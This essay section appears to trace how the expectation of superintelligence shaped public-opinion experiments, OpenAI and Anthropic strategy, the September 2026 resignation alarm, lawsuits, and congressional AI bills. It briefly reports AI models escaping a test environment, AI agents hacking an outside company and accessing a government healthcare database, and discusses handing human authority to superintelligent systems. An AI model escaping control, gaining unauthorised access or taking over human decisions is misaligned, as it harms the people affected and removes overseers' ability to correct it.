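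*Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) gives some evidence that speculative stories can broaden people's concerns. Among people who had no story, 79 per cent of answers named one of three kinds of harm: worse health, loss of services or loss of privacy. People who read stories gave more varied answers, and those who also discussed them gave the most varied. Measured by entropy, a statistic for variety, the answers were equivalent to an even spread over about 5 kinds of harm without a story, 8 with one, and 13 with a story and discussion. But the stories were about medical software, and a story about human extinction might not prompt people to think of so many different harms.

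### What one reading can't test

Most of the experimenters asked their questions right after a single reading or talk, so nobody knows whether the changes lasted a week. A small effect might fade, or it might grow if people encounter the same story every day.

By 2024 Americans had seen a year of headlines about extinction from AI, so many participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments already knew the story, and even the control group had probably read some of those headlines. The experiments therefore measure the effect of reading five more headlines, not of encountering the idea for the first time. If four in ten participants were new to the idea, and the headlines raised their ratings by 0.7 but didn't affect anyone else's, the average rise would be 0.28, the same as in Study 1. The Harvard results make this plausible, but to check it experimenters would have to find people who don't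 know the story, and there are fewer of them every year.

Participants also give up nothing when they tick a box. An experimenter could give each participant $10 to divide between a charity that fights biased software and one that works to prevent extinction. If people who had read about extinction gave less to the first charity than a control group did, that would be better evidence of distraction than any rating. Asking officials or grant-makers to divide a realistic budget would come closer to testing whether institutions are distracted.

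Finally, the alarming texts combined a forecast with a threat, and readers may have reacted to either. An experimenter could separate the two by giving one group a hopeful text about superintelligence, another a frightening one, and a third an equally frightening text about harms AI already causes. If the hopeful text also made people more afraid, the forecast itself would be the most likely cause.

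## What companies, campaigners and lawmakers did with the idea

I. J. Good thought humanity's survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine, provided that people could control it. Since 2015, companies have mostly used the expectation of such a machine as a reason to build it, and campaigners have argued for stopping them on the same grounds.

### A reason to build

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reprints the founding statement, in which the founders expected AI in the extreme case to "reach human performance on virtually every intellectual task". They found it hard to fathom how much such AI could benefit society, and equally hard to imagine the damage it could do if built or used incorrectly. They gave no date for human-level AI, but wrote that when it came within reach, it would be important to have a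 leading research institution that cared more about a good outcome for everyone than about its own interests.

OpenAI predicted on an early mission page that AGI would be "the most significant technology ever created by humans". In its 2018 charter, it defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It argued that advocating safety would not be enough and that OpenAI also had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities". The reasoning is that if somebody is going to build AGI anyway, it matters who does it first, so people who worry about safety should try to lead.

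This argument is weak because other careful people can use it too. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, has long claimed that leading on AI would give it a say in Washington. Each company then has to keep up with the other, which leaves both with less time for safety.

OpenAI had worried in its charter about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead. The typical condition would be that the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited this promise as one of the things that aligned OpenAI's incentives with a good outcome. But OpenAI decides for itself whether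 a rival is careful enough and close enough. By late 2026 Altman was telling people that the singularity had arrived or was about to, and OpenAI was still competing with Anthropic and Google.

In June 2025 Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Like Vinge, he used the language of black holes, but he thought he could describe the future ahead. He predicted that in the 2030s people would still love their families and swim in lakes, intelligence and energy would become abundant, and each new wonder would soon seem routine. He called progress "one smooth curve", which is Kurzweil's idea of the singularity rather than Vinge's.

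Altman called researchers' use of AI to make better AI a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", but added that this was not the same as a system rewriting its own code autonomously. A caption in Fortune (2025) made a stronger claim than Altman's, describing the event horizon as the point at which AI begins to improve itself.

Altman's plan was to solve the alignment problem and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. He gave no reason to think that anyone would solve alignment before the takeoff he had just announced produced a superintelligence. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised parts of the essay but thought Altman was trying to convince people that everything would be fine when "the default is for everything to be not fine".

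### A reason to stop

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ...". Altman, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and hundreds of researchers signed it. The statement doesn't mention superintelligence, so someone who feared only that terrorists would use AI to design a virus could sign it. It also contains no call to stop building anything, which must have made it easier for executives to sign.

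Yudkowsky and Soares were far more specific in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. They claim that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds a superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques". Like Chalmers, they think developers cannot choose the goals of a system they train, and like Bostrom, they expect a superintelligence with the wrong goals to take the resources that people need. They propose an international treaty under which nobody could own more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without monitoring. Countries would use military force to enforce it as a last resort. People who put the danger at 10 per cent might well support a pause, but few would risk a war to enforce it.

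On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, among the signatories. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports more than 50,000 signatures and says the statement built on earlier letters, including the center's own.

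The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks" and says leading experts believe it is less than ten years away. Some do, but the median forecast among the Forecasting Research Institute's experts was 2050 for a roughly similar milestone.

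The signatories didn't all want the same thing. The actor Stephen Fry saw no need to pursue superintelligence at all, whereas the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio discussed how to "safely advance toward" it. Stuart Russell said the proposal only required adequate safety measures and was not a ban "in the usual sense". A prohibition that ends when scientists agree superintelligence can be built safely could last two years or forever, depending on how hard superintelligence is to control.

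Altman and Bengio both expect superintelligence and say that it must be safe, but they disagree about whether people can learn to control it while they are building it. People who think each model teaches developers how to make the next one safer have a reason to continue, while those who think the first serious failure could be too severe to recover from have a reason to stop.

### The alarm of September 2026

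On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He said the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, publicly agreed with him. He put the chance at more than 10 per cent within ten years and said "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

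Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that nobody was calling AI an imminent threat. The researchers were afraid because they expected AI to be able to improve itself soon, which they thought would make it much harder to predict or control.

People had given the same warning before with much less effect. According to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about 1 million in its first two days.

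Lichtenberg suggests that opposition to data centres had made the public more receptive. By September, 77 per cent of Americans in one poll worried that data centres would raise electricity prices. He also describes an "availability cascade", the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which a belief seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he was right.

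Events had also made the feared outcome easier to imagine. In July two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a test environment, and more than 1,100 employees of AI companies then asked the US government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" AI development. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused training its most advanced models in August. Coxon's senior colleagues also supported him.

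Politicians of both parties responded within days. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause development. Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) that Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill. ABC News reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) that the technology industry was divided over whether companies should slow down together.

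### Warnings as evidence in court

On 12 November four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop them from developing more advanced models. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the plaintiffs write that the companies themselves expect AI to begin improving itself in "a runaway process" that makes it superhumanly powerful and impossible to control. The plaintiffs agree ("Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong") and use what is essentially Good's intelligence explosion as a legal argument.

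They quote Altman's remark in 2015, the year he cofounded OpenAI, that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world". He was probably half joking, since he went on to say that in the meantime "there will be great companies created". They also quote Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that things will go "really, really badly". That phrase could cover many outcomes short of extinction, and Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, notes that Amodei put the chance of things going well at three in four.

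According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the plaintiffs call five practices unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement of AI systems
- developing AGI or superintelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

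The complaint about hacking does not depend on machines ever surpassing human intelligence, and the plaintiffs cite cases in which AI agents had already gained unauthorised access to computer systems, including an Australian government healthcare database. The complaint about superintelligence does depend on that forecast, and a judge who believed the executives were sincere would still have to decide whether their fears were well founded. No court had ruled on these claims by mid-November.

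Other plaintiffs have combined present and future dangers. Eight states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), they sought financial penalties and an order barring the company from developing self-improving models unless it could ensure that the models shared human values. Such an order would have done little for the teenagers. The states were using past harms to seek protection against a future one, which is the reverse of what the distraction argument predicts.

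Companies can also face legal trouble for acting on the warnings. Bot Mutiny mentions a separate suit alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division illegally agreed to slow AI development.

### Whether to hand over decisions

Later in November, a dispute broke out over what people should do if AI turns out well. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They compare this to self-driving cars, saying that people should drive much less once such cars are clearly safer than human drivers.

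Mills also collected Amodei's earlier remarks. In February he had said that people would really want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", though he had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, objected to any "handover" of society to AI, and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Elon Musk repeated his view that a superintelligence would treat people "like pet Labradors", nearly the same comparison Butler had made in 1863.

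Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reports that he distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He compared government by AI to autocracy, which he thought would be wrong even if efficient. He also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they talked about human control while building much the same products. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he had not addressed his earlier remarks.

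His distinction works well for cars but badly for the economy. In a 2024 essay, Amodei described one possible future in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think "makes sense to reward in humans", perhaps on the basis of human values. Deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. People could also hand machines control of medicine, then research, then the distribution of income, each time because the machines did it better, and end up governed by them without having voted for it.

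The expectation of superintelligence makes this dispute much harder to avoid. People could hand over a few tasks to machines that did them better and keep the rest. But if machines were better at everything, the argument from self-driving cars would apply to every decision, and anyone who wanted people to stay in charge would need a reason other than skill.

Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists on 30 October that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under human oversight, and that giving AI legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, according to *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026) in Catholic World News. Like Weizenbaum's, his objection to handing over such decisions holds even if the machine makes no more mistakes than people. If an AI orders an air strike that kills the wrong people, somebody should have to answer for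 it. As with the computer judge, though, keeping a person in charge may do more harm than letting the AI decide.

### What the bills assume

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three substantial bills on advanced AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place.

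The provisions can be sorted by asking whether they would still be useful if AI never became too capable for people to control:

| Provision | Bill | Useful anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| Government evaluations of advanced models | All three | Yes, to find models that help with weapons or hacking |
| Power to block dangerous models | All three | Yes |
| Approval before release | MONITOR | Yes, as with new medicines |
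| Liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties | SAFE AI | Yes |
| Government evaluators inside companies | SAFE AI | Partly |
| Power to require limits on how fast capabilities grow | SAFE AI | Mostly not |

Evaluators inside a company can examine a model before the company sells it. This access would matter most if a model could escape or take control during training, but there is already a case for it. The OpenAI agents that hacked an outside company in July were not superintelligent, and the plaintiffs in San Francisco say OpenAI took days to discover the hack.

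Limits on growth differ from most rules because governments ordinarily regulate what a product does, not how quickly the next one improves. Such limits make sense if AI's capability could grow faster than people's ability to control it, which is why Good wanted to "lengthen the transition period" in 1959. They could also give workers time to adapt to losing their jobs, but a government could do that more directly by helping the workers or limiting how employers use AI.

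A speed limit would also be hard to enforce. If a regulator barred companies from improving their models more than 1.5 times as fast as before October 2025, METR's best estimate for Anthropic, 1.9 times, would put it over the limit. But the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, so the company could choose an analysis that showed it was complying.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, a timetable that suits a slow rise in AI capability better than an intelligence explosion. If Cotra's naive extrapolation were correct and superintelligence arrived within a year, the limits would start too late to be used.

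Trahan's bill depends least on machines surpassing us, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. An earlier version relied on independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (July 2026). Its sponsors also wanted uniform national rules instead of differing state laws. Five months later, all three bills left stronger state laws in place, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

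### AI as an ordinary technology

The best-known rival to the expectation of superintelligence is the view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should remain in control of, and that it will change society over decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

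Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people to change how they work. The last step is usually slow. Factory owners took decades to benefit much from electric motors because they had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. Hospitals and banks will be even slower to trust AI with decisions where mistakes are dangerous, so a model that passes every medical exam won't transform medicine right away.

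Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. They argue that people are powerful because of their tools and institutions, and that they will have AI tools of their own. They think people can control a capable system without being cleverer than it is, by limiting what it can access, monitoring it, and building in ways to shut it off, as engineers do with other dangerous machinery.

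They recommend "resilience", which means preparing society to withstand harm from many sources. Governments would fund research on risks, require companies to report incidents, protect whistleblowers and strengthen defences against hacking and disease. They oppose trying to keep powerful AI in a few trusted hands, because this would be hard to enforce as AI gets cheaper and would concentrate power in a few companies whose failures could affect everybody. By this reasoning, Trahan's original audits and incident reports would be sensible, but the SAFE AI Act's speed limit could do more harm than good.

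Critics such as Scott Alexander, in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), reply that a company can use AI to improve AI without waiting for hospitals or factories to adopt it. This is the strongest objection, and METR's findings at Anthropic strengthen it. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that better models would still be adopted slowly, and that Epoch AI found models falling short at ordinary research work. But a superintelligence with harmful goals might act without waiting to be adopted.

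The July escape supports both sides. The ordinary precautions Narayanan and Kapoor recommend might have prevented it, but a leading AI company had not taken enough of them.

Late in 2025 the two wrote an article in the magazine Asterisk with forecasters who had described a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Both sides agreed that AI would not be a normal technology if it soon matched people at nearly everything, and that transparency, audits and incident reports were worth having in either case. Their policy dispute is therefore mainly about measures like speed limits and bans, which would be very valuable if an intelligence explosion is coming but very harmful if it is not.

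### Are the warnings advertising?

Axios reports that critics often accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of talking about dangerous superintelligence to raise their valuations, because saying that a product might end the world implies that it is very powerful. Critics also say this talk is meant to invite regulation that would favour the two companies over smaller rivals.

The second half of the charge has some support. In October 2026 Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim found it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it could even make it harder for the government to stop the release of a dangerous model. He concluded that the company's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns. This is evidence that Anthropic wanted mild regulation, which one would not expect from people who think their product might kill everyone. But it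 doesn't show that they were lying about the danger, because people who believe in a danger can still oppose rules that would cost them money.

Coxon said his post was "not a marketing stunt", and Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reported that he gave up his shares to leave. That is good evidence that he was sincere, but weaker evidence that the executives who stayed were. He did say that executives sounded more afraid in private than in public, which is the opposite of how advertisers behave. OpenAI's pause is better evidence of a company's sincerity, because OpenAI competes by training the best models. Embarrassment over the July escape might explain the pause, but Florida's request that a judge bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight can't, because the pause had already begun in August.

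The warnings have also become a liability. The nonprofits used them to argue for shutting down development, and Mills reports that some AI leaders are privately frustrated by talk of handing decisions to machines because it feeds a public backlash. In its filing with the US securities regulator, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover. This was at least partly a legal precaution, because companies that sell shares to the public have to disclose serious risks.

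Few people buy software because of warnings that AI could cause human extinction, so if the warnings work as advertising, they probably work on investors and on engineers who want to do important work. Sincere warnings can have this effect too. Altman may have meant what he said about the end of the world and also known that it would interest people in his company.

Sincere insiders can be wrong, too. In *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people*, Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. Three years later, METR was still trying to measure whether such self-improvement had begun.

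### Without the idea

Nobody can know whether anyone would have founded OpenAI in 2015 without Good, Vinge and Yudkowsky. Its founders cited the prospect of human-level AI, and Altman credits Yudkowsky with an important part in the decision. But Google had bought the AI company DeepMind the year before, and neural networks were already achieving the best results at recognising images and speech. Large companies would probably have spent heavily on AI anyway. They might not have written a charter promising to stop competing, as OpenAI did, although OpenAI has not yet stopped.

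The September alarm shows that the idea has little effect on its own. Leike, Sharma and Coxon gave much the same warning within two and a half years of each other, yet one of them reached about a hundred times as many people as another. Data centres, the July escape, senior colleagues and luck may all have contributed to the difference. But perhaps none of these would have led to talk of extinction in the Senate if researchers had not spent decades developing the argument.

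Most of the provisions in the three bills are weak evidence of the idea's influence, because governments also require testing, inspections and manufacturer liability for products that nobody expects to design their own successors, such as medicines and aircraft. The limit on how fast capabilities grow is stronger evidence, since lawmakers would have had little reason to think of it if nobody had feared that machines could advance too fast for people to control. But a historian would need the drafts and letters behind the SAFE AI Act to find out whether its sponsors feared an intelligence explosion or wanted to give workers more time.
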